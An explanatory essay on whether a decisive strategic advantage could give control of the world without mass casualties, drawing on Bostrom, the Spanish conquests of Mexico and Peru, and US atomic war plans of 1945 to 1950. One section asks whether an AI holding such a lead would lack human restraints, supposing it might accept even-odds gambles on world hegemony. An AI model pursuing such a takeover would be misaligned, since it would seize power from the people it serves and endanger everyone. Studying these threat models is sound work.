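# Whether a technological lead can give control of the world without massive collateral damage

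## What does it mean to gain control of the world through technology?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other sources of power large enough for its holder to dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about what might happen if someone built AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The situation itself predates the term. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic weapons, and some prominent people wanted it to act before the Soviet Union caught up.

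Someone with a large technological lead would still have to act to gain control of the world, and that could involve anything from signing a treaty to fighting a nuclear war. The main questions are whether anyone could turn such a lead into control without killing very large numbers of people or doing comparable harm, and, if so, whether it would be right. Both questions need careful wording because "control" and "harm" can each mean several different things.

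### The lead and the singleton

KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, gives Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom uses the related term "singleton" for a single decision-making agency at the highest level, strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems, such as an arms race, in which everybody would gain if all sides stopped but nobody dares to stop alone. Bostrom (2005) had already used the term before the book, in *What is a Singleton?*, where he wrote that such an agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

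Very different regimes fit that description, so we can infer very little about how a singleton's subjects live from the fact that it exists. A democratic world republic would be a singleton, and so would a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that stayed almost out of sight and enforced a few background rules. Bostrom even allowed for a moral code that spreads because its followers favor one another, until there is no longer any advantage in staying outside it.

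Having the advantage also doesn't guarantee a singleton, because the holder is able to form one but may choose not to. Bostrom thought that the United States may have had a decisive military advantage, or been within reach of one, during its atomic monopoly, but it did not form a singleton. Followers also catch up. For six technologies that both superpowers valued, from the fission bomb to the missile with several warheads, he put the leader's gap over the nearest follower at between 1 and 60 months, including 49 months for the fission bomb.

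AI might make a short lead count for more. In Bostrom's example, a project needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence. It spends nine months reaching the point where the system does most of the work of improving itself, and only three more on the rest. A rival starts six months later. When the leader finishes, the rival is still three months short of the point where its own progress would take off, so a modest gap on the calendar has become an enormous gap in ability. (The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest note to KatjaGrace's summary, doubted that a small project could pull so far ahead of the rest of the world.)

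### Five achievements that go by one name

Talk of "winning" or "taking over" conflates five things a leading power might do to a rival: destroy it, defeat it, disarm it, compel it to obey, or govern it long-term.

Destruction requires the least capability. An attacker needs only enough explosive power or a deadly enough pathogen, and a way to deliver it. It does not have to know where its rival keeps its weapons, or even survive. An attacker that wiped out its enemies and perished with them would have destroyed the world without dominating it. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction or the threat of it, and may require a position that no existing or future attack could overturn.

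Defeating a rival means breaking its armed forces or their will to fight. That takes armies, supplies and usually a lot of time, and afterwards the loser may still have a government, a population and the knowledge to rearm.

Disarming a rival depends above all on information, because the attacker has to find every weapon that matters and reach all of them before the rival can fire. Most of the vocabulary of nuclear war concerns this problem. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. A second strike is retaliation with whatever forces survive. Counterforce means aiming at military forces, while countervalue means aiming at cities and industry. The blog essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds decapitation, a strike on a country's leaders and on the communications through which they command their nuclear forces. Even a perfect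 counterforce strike would leave a country's factories, scientists and grievances in place, so the country could rebuild its forces unless somebody kept watch afterward.

To compel a government to obey, the stronger side needs a threat that the government believes and terms that the government prefers to having the threat carried out. It also needs someone on the other side who can still order a surrender, and there may be no such person if it has killed its rival's leaders. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes capabilities that a state can show openly, which may therefore work by threat alone, from those that rivals could neutralize if they knew about them. A state has to use a secret weapon to benefit from it, so relying on secret weapons tends to do more harm.

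Governing, by contrast, means collecting taxes, keeping order, putting down revolts and detecting hidden weapons programs, year after year. Missiles are nearly useless for most of this. It takes officials, police, informants, local people willing to cooperate, and at least grudging acceptance from the rest. Bostrom's "complete world domination" must include some form of government, or at least compulsion that never lapses. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* sets a lower bar, on which an actor ultimately dominates if it can permanently halt its rivals' technological development while continuing its own. Such an actor would not have to govern other countries, but it would have to inspect them and enforce the halt indefinitely.

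### Why a holder might not use it

Bostrom gave several reasons why a human government or group with a decisive advantage might not use it, and asked whether each reason would also restrain an AI with such an advantage.

One difference is that an AI might be more willing than people or governments to take large risks. A person will seldom stake everything she owns on a coin toss that would double it, and a state will seldom stake all its territory on a one-in-ten chance of a tenfold expansion, because each further gain usually matters less to them than the one before. But an AI might have goals on which twice the resources are worth exactly twice as much. It would then be indifferent to the coin toss and would accept slightly better odds. Larks, a commenter on KatjaGrace's summary, applied this to the atomic monopoly, arguing that the United States would probably have declined even odds of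 world hegemony or destruction, while an AI with no aversion to risk might have accepted them. An AI also need not behave like the many people and organizations that don't try to maximize anything, and instead settle for an outcome that is good enough, refuse certain acts whatever the payoff, or do what their role seems to require.

People also hold back because they doubt they would succeed. Revolutionaries who topple a government often fail to achieve what they promised, and that record discourages anyone considering an irreversible step with no precedent. Bostrom supposed that a superintelligence might foresee the likely results more clearly and hesitate less.

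People who seize power together also risk being shut out by their own allies. Suppose a hundred people are in a position to seize power. Sixty of them could shut out the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty could shut out the other twenty-five, and then twenty of the thirty-five could shut out the other fifteen. Each of the hundred has good reason to leave the existing rules alone, since nobody can be sure of ending up in the final group. An AI that is a single unified agent has no internal factions, so it doesn't face this risk.

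The last consideration is cost, which for Bostrom included moral, economic, political and human costs. He thought the cost of trying to conquer the world by nuclear war would have been almost unthinkable even during the atomic monopoly, but he expected it to fall as the lead grew. He imagined a nation so far ahead that it could disarm every other nation at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and hardly anything damaged, and wrote that such a first strike would be "a lot more tempting". He also imagined a nation that could get the same result by persuading most of the world's people to give up their arms.

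The comparison with AI is weaker than it may look. Bostrom showed that a machine *might* lack each restraint, but the machines people build may still have them. His comparison also concerns an AI that holds the advantage for itself. A government that held it through an AI would still have its voters, rival ministries and scruples, although good advice from the AI might reduce its doubts and the losses it expects. Better technology removes the prospect of losses more directly than it removes any other restraint.

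*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* differs from Bostrom in including willingness to act in the definition, because a capability nobody would ever use hardly counts as an advantage. Its example is a pathogen that kills 99 percent of humanity and spares a chosen few. A terrorist group might see that as a route to domination, but a democracy could not. The argument has some merit, but it has the odd consequence that whether a state has a decisive advantage depends partly on the expected death toll. Bostrom's narrower definition seems better to work with. Governments sometimes do in a crisis what they called unthinkable a year earlier, and a definition based on their current scruples would then have to change overnight.

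### Which harms to count

A plan that kills few people in the attack itself can still be terrible. Retaliation may kill far more people than the attack did, including some of the attacker's own people and some in countries that took no part. A wider war adds to the harm as other states join in, armies advance, and food and medicine stop moving. Environmental effects, which in a nuclear war include fallout and changes to the climate, can reach people on the far side of the world.

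The remaining harm, loss of liberty afterwards, is easy to leave out because it causes no immediate deaths. Bostrom explained why it could be worse under a singleton than under an ordinary tyranny. When a single state goes bad, other states may overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people that life could be different, but a singleton has no other states outside it to do these things. He also thought that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton permanently stable, in which case the loss of liberty could last indefinitely. He warned too that creating a singleton by force could be costly and risky where the other powers were still strong.

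All five should be counted, whether or not anyone intended them. Deciding how long to keep counting is harder, and the choice makes an enormous difference in the best-known case of small forces overthrowing great empires.

### The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru

JoshuaFox, a reader of KatjaGrace's summary, proposed the Spaniards in sixteenth-century America as an example of decisive strategic advantage. Another reader, SteveG, was unconvinced. He argued that the Spaniards had won by seizing or killing the opposing leaders and by accidentally spreading diseases to which they were immune. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, later developed the example in a piece for AI Impacts. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* argues that a small force with a moderate edge in technology and cunning can sometimes conquer a large part of the world.

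According to Kokotajlo, Hernán Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, facing an Aztec empire of several million people. He gathered allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule. He took the emperor hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlán, a city of more than 200,000, and ruled through him for a time. An uprising drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses in the summer of 1520. Cortés returned in May 1521 and took the city with about 1,000 Spanish troops and somewhere between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, so Spaniards made up about one in a hundred of his army, possibly fewer.

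Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he reached Inca territory in 1532, in the middle of a civil war and an epidemic. He asked the emperor for a peaceful meeting, ambushed his retinue, and took him captive. Pizarro used the emperor to give orders to the empire for months before murdering him. The Spaniards then allied with some of the Inca generals, took the capital, Cuzco, and governed through puppet rulers.

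Smallpox affected the conquests of both the Aztecs and the Incas. According to the historical review *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, it came to Mexico in 1520 with an expedition that the governor of Cuba had sent to replace Cortés. It spread to Tenochtitlán within five months and killed leaders as well as soldiers. It reached the Inca lands before the Spaniards did.

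The population losses that followed are among the worst on record. Newson (1993), in *The Demographic Collapse of Native Peoples of the Americas, 1492-1650*, reports that Peru's population fell from about 9 million to 600,000 by 1620. She reports that central Mexico's fell to about 1 million, from a starting figure that historians dispute but place between 10 and 25 million. The two regions together therefore lost between 17 and 32 million people. For the Americas as a whole, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, combined 119 regional estimates to get a population of 60.5 million before 1492, with a plausible range of roughly 45 to 78 million. A century later, the population had fallen by about 90 percent. Koch and colleagues calculate that forest regrowth on abandoned farmland removed enough carbon dioxide from the air to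 contribute to a slight global cooling.

These figures measure population decline, which reflects falling births as well as deaths. They don't show how many people the conquerors killed directly. Winter, in *Conquest*, cites a 1542 account by the Dominican priest Bartolomé de Las Casas that described massacres by Cortés and Pizarro. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* explains that scholars still disagree about what caused the overall collapse. The more widely accepted view is that native Americans had no inherited defense against the new diseases. The other view treats disease as one cause among several, along with war, killings, ruined infrastructure and falling birth rates. Newson thinks epidemics are essential to any explanation but insufficient on their own.

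In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Matthew Barnett objected that the conquests were mainly due to disease and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. Kokotajlo answered that the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and no help from disease. He added that even after losing 90 percent of their people, the American empires would have outnumbered the invaders many times over. Barnett replied that such losses also destroy a society's chain of command, so the survivors don't function as a smaller version of the same society.

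In Mexico, the dates of the epidemics support Kokotajlo's view. Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues (2002) estimate in *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* that smallpox killed 5 to 8 million people in 1519 and 1520. That is a fifth to a third of the population, using the high estimate of 25 million inhabitants. Those deaths were a catastrophe, and enough to throw an army into confusion, but they were far short of nine-tenths of the population. The epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576 killed another 7 to 17 million, when Spain had already ruled Mexico for decades. Acuna-Soto and colleagues suspect that these were native fevers, carried by rodents and made worse by drought, so the Spaniards may not have brought them.

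Yet the same dates make the conquest look like a worse model for a takeover without massive collateral damage. If Barnett is right, the conquistadors needed mass death to win. A few hundred men could have won by alliance and kidnapping if Kokotajlo is right, but people kept dying for generations under the order they set up. Under either account, you can't infer the size of the harm from the size of the conquering force. Kokotajlo did not claim otherwise; he called the conquistadors successful only in the sense that they achieved their goals.

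The Spaniards' local allies also did badly. One commenter on KatjaGrace's summary noted that local rebels had joined the Spaniards in large numbers, mistakenly assuming they would keep a favored position afterwards. In Mexico, the Spaniards broke the treaties they had signed with these allies.

The Spanish were slow to establish lasting government. Tenochtitlán fell about two years after Cortés landed, but in Peru a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, escaped, raised a rebellion and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, and Spanish dominance was not complete until 1572. One reader of Kokotajlo's post objected to calling it a conquest at all, since most people in the region lived outside effective Spanish control until much later. Kokotajlo replied that what counts is the point after which the conquered have no realistic chance of throwing the invaders out, even if the worst takes another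 century to arrive. In Peru the harm lasted longer than that, and by Newson's account the native population did not begin to recover until the second half of the eighteenth century.

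## Could the United States have conquered the Soviet Union while only it had the bomb?

The Spaniards conquered Mexico and Peru by fighting alongside local armies and capturing the emperors. The United States had no such advantages inside the Soviet Union. It had the atomic bomb, which it first tested in July 1945, and a bomber force meant to carry it. The Soviet Union did not test its own bomb until August 1949. During those four years, American officers planned how to use the bomb and the bombers. By 1949 they thought an all-out atomic attack could kill millions of people and knock out about a third of Soviet industry, but they did not think it would make the Soviet government surrender.

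### The first request for bombs

In September 1945, weeks after Japan surrendered, the United States had enough material for one or two atomic bombs. Planners under Major General Lauris Norstad of the Army Air Forces calculated that it needed at least 123 and ideally 466, according to the War Department's *Atomic Bomb Production* (1945).

The planners wanted enough bombs to cripple an enemy at the start of a war, and they assumed that for the next ten years the enemy would be the Soviet Union. They listed 66 Soviet cities that they estimated made 95 percent of the country's aircraft, 97 percent of its tanks and 45 percent of its steel. Fifteen of these cities held the bulk of most major industries. They reckoned that three well-placed bombs would throw a modern city of any size into chaos. The plan allotted 39 bombs to the fifteen cities, with three each for ten of them, two each for four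 and one for the last. The planners added ten bombs for bases that the enemy might seize within range of the United States, and ten for cutting off the battlefield at places such as the Dardanelles and the Suez Canal, for a total of 59. Destroying all 66 cities would take 204 bombs, or 224 with the same additions.

The planners assumed that 35 percent of the bombers would be lost over the Soviet Union. In its early days over Europe, the American Eighth Air Force had never lost more than 28 percent on one mission. The planners also assumed that slightly more than three in four of the bombs dropped would land close enough to the target. They therefore expected 48 percent of the bombs that took off to land close enough (0.65 × 0.75 is a little over 0.48). Dividing 59 and 224 by 0.48 gives the two totals in the request.

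Major General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, replied that the numbers were excessive, though he didn't object to the aim. He thought the planners underrated the weapon, since Hiroshima no longer existed as a city even though the bomb had flattened only part of it. With one bomb per city and nothing else changed, the same calculation gives 73 and 179 bombs. The United States had fewer than even 73 bombs in the middle of 1948.

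### What the country had

In early 1947, the American stockpile probably consisted of parts for about seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. It was presumably no larger in 1946. *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle 2026), an essay on the gap between American atomic plans and forces, puts the total at barely fifty in June 1948 and 170 in 1949. It reached 292 in June 1950, after the monopoly had ended.

The United States was less able to deliver atomic bombs than the numbers suggest. Strategic Air Command, which the Army Air Forces set up in March 1946 for long-range bombing, had half its proper manpower in 1947 and only 22 B-29 bombers that could carry an atomic bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, held the bombs and controlled their assembly. It guarded its secrets so closely that, until the end of 1947, few of the officers planning an atomic war knew what the weapons could do.

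General Curtis LeMay took over the command in the autumn of 1948. In his foreword to *Bomber* (2012), Meilinger's history of the command's early years, General John Shaud writes that LeMay found a few B-29 groups with half their aircraft out of action and only partly trained crews. When LeMay staged a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, most of the bombers missed by a mile or more. The command improved slowly, and according to Battle, 44 percent of its aircraft were ready for combat in 1949.

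Distance was another obstacle. The B-29 could strike targets about 2,000 miles from its base and return, which wasn't enough to reach the main Soviet cities from American soil, so the planners counted on airfields in Britain, Egypt and Okinawa. Only one runway in the Cairo-Suez area was longer than 7,000 feet, and nobody was sure it could handle a B-29 carrying an atomic bomb. Officers rated the 6,000-foot runways in Britain as inadequate for the B-29. The bombs themselves were stored in the United States and had to be flown out in pieces, on cargo planes that were busy supplying Berlin during the Soviet blockade of 1948. The newer B-36 had a radius of 5,000 miles and could reach any part of the Soviet Union from Alaska. It joined the force in 1948, but no version could carry atomic bombs until 1949.

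### The war plans

American policy rejected preventive war, so the military planned for a war that the Soviet Union would begin. The first series of plans, Pincher, dates from 1946. Its air planners chose seventeen cities that accounted for 67 percent of Soviet oil production as the first atomic targets. General Frank Everest of the air force admitted there would not be enough planes "at any time in the near future" to use all the bases on the charts.

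The Broiler plan followed in 1947, with 34 bombs for 24 cities, including seven for Moscow. If the Soviet Union fought on, the bombers would repeat the attack. The planners assumed a stockpile of at least 100 bombs because the Atomic Energy Commission had not told them how few there were. Air force leaders privately accepted that some B-29 crews would have to fly one-way missions. Under the Halfmoon plan, from the spring of 1948, Western troops would make a fighting retreat to the Rhine while the bombers attacked 210 industrial targets. The planners expected the first 70 bombs to destroy 72 percent of Soviet oil production.

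Trojan, adopted in January 1949, called for an attack on seventy cities in about thirty days. Bombers would strike the thirty most important in the first two weeks while reconnaissance planes photographed the other forty, which the air force knew too little about to bomb straight away. Offtackle, drafted during 1949, became the country's emergency war plan in February 1950. It called for more than 600 bombers to fly about 6,000 sorties and hit 104 cities in the first stage.

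Until 1949, the planners wanted far more bombs than the country had:

| Date | Plan | Bombs the planners wanted | Bombs in the stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Army Air Forces request | 123 to 466 | Material for one or two |
| 1947 | Broiler | 34 per attack, from a stock of at least 100 | Parts for about seven early in the year |
| 1948 | Halfmoon | At least 70 | About 50 in June |
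| 1949 | Trojan | 147 | 170 |
| 1950 | Offtackle | 220 in the first stage | 292 in June |

None of the planners expected bombing to hold back the Soviet army in the first weeks. According to Battle, there were 175 Soviet and 75 East European divisions in 1948, against fewer than 20 American and West European ones. American intelligence put the whole Soviet army at 2.5 million men, so many of its divisions were probably well below full strength, but they still greatly outnumbered the forces facing them.

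*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) summarized an intelligence timetable for a Soviet offensive that year. Soviet troops could reach the Rhine within 5 to 10 days, the Seine within 25, and the Pyrenees and the Atlantic within 50 to 60. Italy and Scandinavia would fall by about day 75, most of the Middle East by day 80, and the area around the Suez Canal by day 175. The intelligence officers drew up the timetable without knowing when or how heavily the United States would attack with atomic bombs, so it probably understates the difficulty of the later stages. The first stages depended on fuel and ammunition already in dumps near the borders, which Trojan's bombers would not hit.

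A long war would have followed the atomic attack. Trojan described the attack as the opening of a "main offensive effort in Western Eurasia", in which the Allies would first secure bases and sea routes and only later advance on land. The plan did not yet cover the stages after the first month in any detail. Harmon and his colleagues were thinking in years, since they expected a shortage of synthetic rubber to become critical only in the second year of the war.

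The official war aims also fell short of conquest. The United States planned to defeat the Soviet Union and limit its arms, but not to govern it. The National Security Council wanted to end Soviet control of other countries and leave Russia too weak to wage a war of aggression, and it allowed for the possibility that a Bolshevik regime would survive in part of the country.

### The Harmon report

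In October 1948, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what the planned atomic attack would achieve. They assigned the question to a committee of six officers, two each from the army, navy and air force, under Lieutenant General H. R. Harmon. The committee reported in May 1949. It assumed that every bomb in Trojan's first phase would reach its target area, because the Joint Chiefs had asked for a separate study of whether the bombers could get through.

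The committee estimated the damage in two ways. It examined seven sets of targets one by one, including oil, steel, aircraft and railways. It also compared the area the bombs would damage with the total area of all Soviet cities of more than 50,000 people, assuming that industry is mostly where people live. The bombs would wreck ordinary houses and light buildings over about 650 square miles, roughly a quarter of that total.

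Harmon and colleagues assumed that every bomb would kill 20,000 people and injure 30,000. These figures seem to come from Hiroshima, which had 35,000 people per square mile and lost about 15,000 of them, or 43 percent, for each square mile destroyed. The Soviet target cities averaged 10,000 people per square mile, so the same share would mean about 4,300 deaths per square mile. Each bomb would damage nearly five square miles and so kill around 21,000 people.

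The committee's totals were 2.7 million killed and 4 million injured among the 28 million people in the seventy cities. Dividing these totals by the rates per bomb gives about 133 to 135 bombs, slightly fewer than the 147 in Battle's account of Trojan. The difference may be the bombs that, according to the committee, the planners had set aside for Soviet atomic plants.

The committee thought 2.7 million deaths might be an upper limit, because both bombs in Japan had exploded during people's daily routine, and at Hiroshima the all-clear had just sounded after an air-raid warning. Soviet houses were also sturdier than Japanese ones, and shelters or evacuation could save many people. But the figure covers only people killed by the bombs in the cities. It leaves out deaths from hunger and cold among the homeless, soldiers on both sides, civilians in the countries that the Soviet army would overrun,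 and victims of retaliation. The committee expected the Soviet Union to answer with every weapon of mass destruction it had, though the Joint Chiefs replied that it would do so anyway.

The committee expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, though not permanently. The oil industry would be hit hardest, losing 60 to 75 percent of its refining and 70 to 95 percent of its capacity to make high-grade aviation fuel. Steelmaking would fall by 35 to 50 percent, and electric power would hardly be affected. The Soviet air force might run critically short of fuel in the second month of the war, which could cripple its later campaigns. But the committee also noted that the Soviet Union could make about three times as much fuel as Germany ever could during the Second World War. German factories had raised output of essential weapons under heavy bombing until 1944.

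The committee concluded that the attack "would not, per se, bring about capitulation" or seriously weaken the leadership's control over the people. It expected most Soviet citizens to see the attack as proof that their government had been right about foreigners, and to become more willing to fight. The committee pointed to Leningrad, which held out through a two-year siege and more than 350,000 casualties. It found no organized underground movement that might turn on the government, and thought the secret police would prevent one from forming. Resistance was more likely in Eastern Europe, where many people wanted to be rid of Soviet rule.

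The committee thought the Allies could exploit the period of shock and chaos after the bombing if they moved quickly with troops and propaganda. In an appendix on morale, it considered what would happen if the Communist leadership collapsed, which it thought highly improbable. Russia might then fall into anarchy or break up into regional fiefdoms, or surviving officials might rebuild the Communist state. Some areas might accept governments friendly to the West, but only if Allied soldiers took control right after the bombing, among hungry people who resented them. The Allies had no army for this, since they expected to be retreating across Europe at the time.

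The committee also found that the United States knew too little about the Soviet atomic program to assign any bombs to it and that the bombs aimed at the seventy cities would probably not destroy much of it. So even a perfect attack in the summer of 1949 would probably have left the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb that August, still able to build one.

The officers still supported using the bomb if war came, though they regarded it as one part of a much larger war. They called it the only means of doing rapid and serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and expected an early attack to save many Allied lives in the fighting afterwards.

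### Whether the bombers would get through

Kenneth Condit's official history, *JCS and National Policy*, describes how the Joint Chiefs disagreed over whether the attack would work as planned, the question they had kept from Harmon. In December 1948 General Hoyt Vandenberg, head of the air force, assured the other chiefs that it would. He argued that Soviet anti-aircraft guns were ineffective above 25,000 feet, that Soviet radar gave too little warning, and that the Soviets had hardly any fighters that could operate at night or in bad weather. Admiral Louis Denfeld, head of the navy, answered that Vandenberg's case rested on assumptions unsupported by known facts.

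Both men had budgets to defend, because the navy wanted a giant aircraft carrier that could launch atomic bombers and the air force thought the country didn't need it. But the Joint Intelligence Committee, which served all the services, largely took Denfeld's side in March 1949. It considered the air force's description of Soviet defenses broadly accurate, but warned that they might well be stronger than they looked because there was so little information about them. It also found no support for the air force's prediction that the attack would halve Soviet industrial output.

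The accuracy of the bombing was also doubtful. Harmon and colleagues assumed that half the bombs would land within 3,000 feet of the aiming point. Most crews had missed by at least 5,280 feet at Dayton, an American city where they faced no enemy fire.

The first thorough evaluation came in February 1950, after the monopoly had ended. A new Pentagon group for testing weapons plans found that Strategic Air Command could support only a third of the sorties in Offtackle, and only if it had priority in using the military's cargo planes. According to Battle, the group also expected Soviet defenses to destroy half the bombers in a daylight attack or a third in a night attack. Offtackle was a larger plan than Trojan, and Soviet defenses had improved, so these figures don't apply exactly to early 1949, but they suggest that Harmon's assumption of complete success was far too generous. His committee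 calculated that if only half of Trojan's bombs reached their targets, they would kill about 1.5 million people and damage around 13 percent of Soviet urban areas.

This result counts against the idea that a technological lead allows a clean victory. Even a failed or partial attack, which would have weakened the Soviet Union less, would have killed more than a million people and started a world war.

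### The argument over whether the lead was decisive

In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would give a decisive strategic advantage and that a two-year lead probably would not. He asked readers who knew the history to correct him. He reasoned mainly from cost. The first atomic bombs cost about as much per person killed as firebombing, even including the cost of developing them. By 1950, when the stockpile held more than a hundred bombs, they were about ten times cheaper.

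One reader who agreed with him thought the time needed to destroy each target was a better measure than cost. Firebombing had taken whole campaigns, while a single bomber that got through could now cripple a city.

The Soviet Union had almost no way of striking American factories, and the United States could have kept making bombs during a war. Its stockpile grew by more than 120 bombs between 1949 and the middle of 1950. Soviet fuel stocks, meanwhile, would have been shrinking. The United States might well have won such a war in the end, which also supports Christiano's view.

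But winning a long war is much less than Bostrom's "complete world domination". Christiano also assumed a deadlier bomb than the planners expected, with about 100,000 deaths per weapon, five times Harmon's rate for Soviet cities. And killing people cheaply only helps conquer a country if its government gives in.

The Soviet record in the Second World War gives little reason to expect that. The German invasion of 1941 and 1942 took much of the country's best farmland and industry, but the Soviet government moved factories east and kept fighting. Historians usually put total Soviet deaths in the war at around 27 million, about ten times the 2.7 million that Harmon expected Trojan to kill. The atomic attack would have differed in concentrating its damage in a single month, on the industrial cities and their skilled workers, and this time there would have been no American aid. A population worn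 out by one war might also have been less able to endure another. Anyone who thinks the attack would have broken the Soviet government has to show that these differences would have outweighed the much smaller death toll.

Several of Christiano's readers questioned whether American bombers could have delivered the bombs. The bombers were slow, jet fighters were coming into service, and even a moderate loss rate would have wasted a small stockpile. One reader doubted that a single bomb would have reached the Soviet Union. That seems too pessimistic for a night attack before 1949, because Soviet radar was poor.

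Western Europe was the greater difficulty. Another reader pointed out that the Soviet army would surely have marched west if the United States had bombed Moscow. The United States could not have protected Paris or Rome, and it would later have had to fight its way back through the countries it was trying to save. Even without an atomic bomb, the Soviet Union had something close to a deterrent, because its army could threaten tens of millions of Europeans.

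The same reader observed that nobody knew how long the lead would last. Groves expected the Soviet Union to need twenty years. A four-year lead is a reason to act quickly, but American leaders could not have known theirs was that short. This reader thought the United States would have needed a lead of about ten years, enough to develop hydrogen bombs and better means of delivery. That estimate fits the evidence better than Christiano's. In 1949 the United States was relying on propeller bombers and incomplete maps. With the hundreds of long-range missiles it had by the mid-1960s, it could have dictated terms to the Soviet Union of 1945.

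### From 1946 to 1949, and what a crash program might have changed

The American advantage varied over the four years of monopoly. The Soviet Union was weakest in 1946, when much of its western territory was in ruins and it had little protection against high-flying bombers, but the United States had hardly any bombs then. With a stockpile of seven and the air force's own figure of 48 percent, three or four would have worked. By the standard of three bombs to a city, that was enough only for Moscow. At Harmon's rate, the attack would have killed roughly 70,000 people and left the Soviet army, the other 65 cities on the list and the atomic program intact. Killing Stalin might have thrown the government into confusion, but it might also have left no one with the authority to surrender.

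By 1949, the United States had enough bombs for Trojan, and a new commander was turning Strategic Air Command into a serious force. The United States could have done enormous damage, but it couldn't have occupied the Soviet Union, found its atomic plants or held Western Europe. The first Soviet test was only months away. During its monopoly, the United States never had both a large stockpile and a dependable way of delivering it.

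The United States could have had more bombs sooner. The planners of September 1945 noted that no production program existed, and President Truman cut the military budget over the following years. In 1948, he set a ceiling of $15 billion for the 1950 budget, although the services had asked for $29 billion. The cost of the bombs was not the main limit. Christiano cites an estimate of $25 million per bomb. If that is in dollars of the time, the 123 bombs in the minimum request would have cost about $3 billion, a fifth of one year's budget under Truman's ceiling.

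Making the uranium and plutonium was the slow part. It took huge plants, and once those were running at capacity, output could not be raised much without building more, which would have taken years. Even so, the stockpile more than tripled between the middle of 1948 and 1949. An all-out effort from the end of the war might have produced the 1949 stockpile by 1947 or 1948, though this is a guess. The United States could also have kept its experienced wartime bomber crews instead of sending them home, and lengthened the runways in Britain and Egypt.

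Rebuilding after demobilization took a long time even with plenty of money. In 1950, Truman's advisers called for a major expansion of the armed forces in the policy paper NSC-68, and by 1953 the military budget had reached $48 billion. According to Battle, Strategic Air Command became a highly capable force in 1954. A similar effort that began only after the troops had gone home in 1946 might have taken until 1950 to produce results.

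A faster program would have made an atomic attack deadlier and more likely to reach its targets, but it would not have helped the Americans find those targets. They had no spies inside the Soviet Union before 1949, and much of what they knew about its factories came from interviewing former soldiers who had fought there. They would also have needed to keep millions of men under arms after 1945 to shield Western Europe and then occupy Russia, a much larger undertaking than building bombs. The Soviets would have noticed. Their army was strongest where the United States was weakest, and Truman feared that even the appearance of rearming would provoke them into war.

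## Could threats or an offer of shared control have worked without a war?

The United States might have kept the Soviet Union from building atomic bombs without conquering it. Soviet leaders might have let in inspectors and given up their bomb program if they had expected an atomic war otherwise. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the West to threaten such a war, but no American president ever did. In 1946 the American government instead offered to hand atomic energy over to an international body, and eventually to give up its own bombs, if every other country accepted the same controls. The Soviet Union turned the offer down.

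### Russell's ultimatum

Russell was writing his first article about the bomb when he heard that a second one had fallen on Nagasaki. In the manuscript, since published by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre, he wished for an international authority to control all uranium and have the sole right to make bombs, but he expected both the United States and the Soviet Union to refuse. As a "less Utopian and less desirable" course, he suggested that America use its temporary superiority to make other countries disarm unless they joined it in a close military alliance. He thought this might take one or two short wars, which he was sure America would win, but he feared that the American government had too much respect for international justice to try it.

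He was blunter in a letter to his friend Gamel Brenan on 1 September 1945. He told her that the world could be saved only if America made war on Russia within two years and used the atomic bomb to establish a world empire, but that he "should not dream of advocating" this.

Within weeks Russell was publicly advocating something close to it. His article "Humanity's Last Chance" appeared in the British magazine *Cavalcade* on 20 October 1945. He thought it so important that he sent it before publication to the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and to Henry Luce, the American publisher of *Time* and *Life*. Russell wanted the United States and other willing countries to form a confederation strong enough to keep the peace, and to press the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviets still refused after time to reflect, he thought a war against them could be justified. *Bertrand Russell and Preventive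 War* (Perkins, 1994) reconstructs his argument as setting four conditions for such a war: peaceful persuasion had to have failed, the war had to be winnable without exhausting the winners, the world government had to be democratic, and the purpose had to be a system in which wars were less likely.

Russell also wrote that a *casus belli*, or pretext for war, "would not be difficult to find" (quoted in Blitz, *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*). At the end of the article, Russell described a fallback in which America could keep its monopoly on atomic bombs and protect any country that allied with it and agreed not to make them. Perkins points out that this resembles NATO, which was founded four years later.

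Russell had believed since the First World War that only a world government with overwhelming force could end war. In *Russell's leviathan*, Lippincott compares this view to that of Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people escape civil war by submitting to a ruler strong enough to overawe them all. In both cases, the difficulty is establishing such a ruler. Russell usually expected one dominant country to establish the world government, and in 1945 the United States was the obvious candidate.

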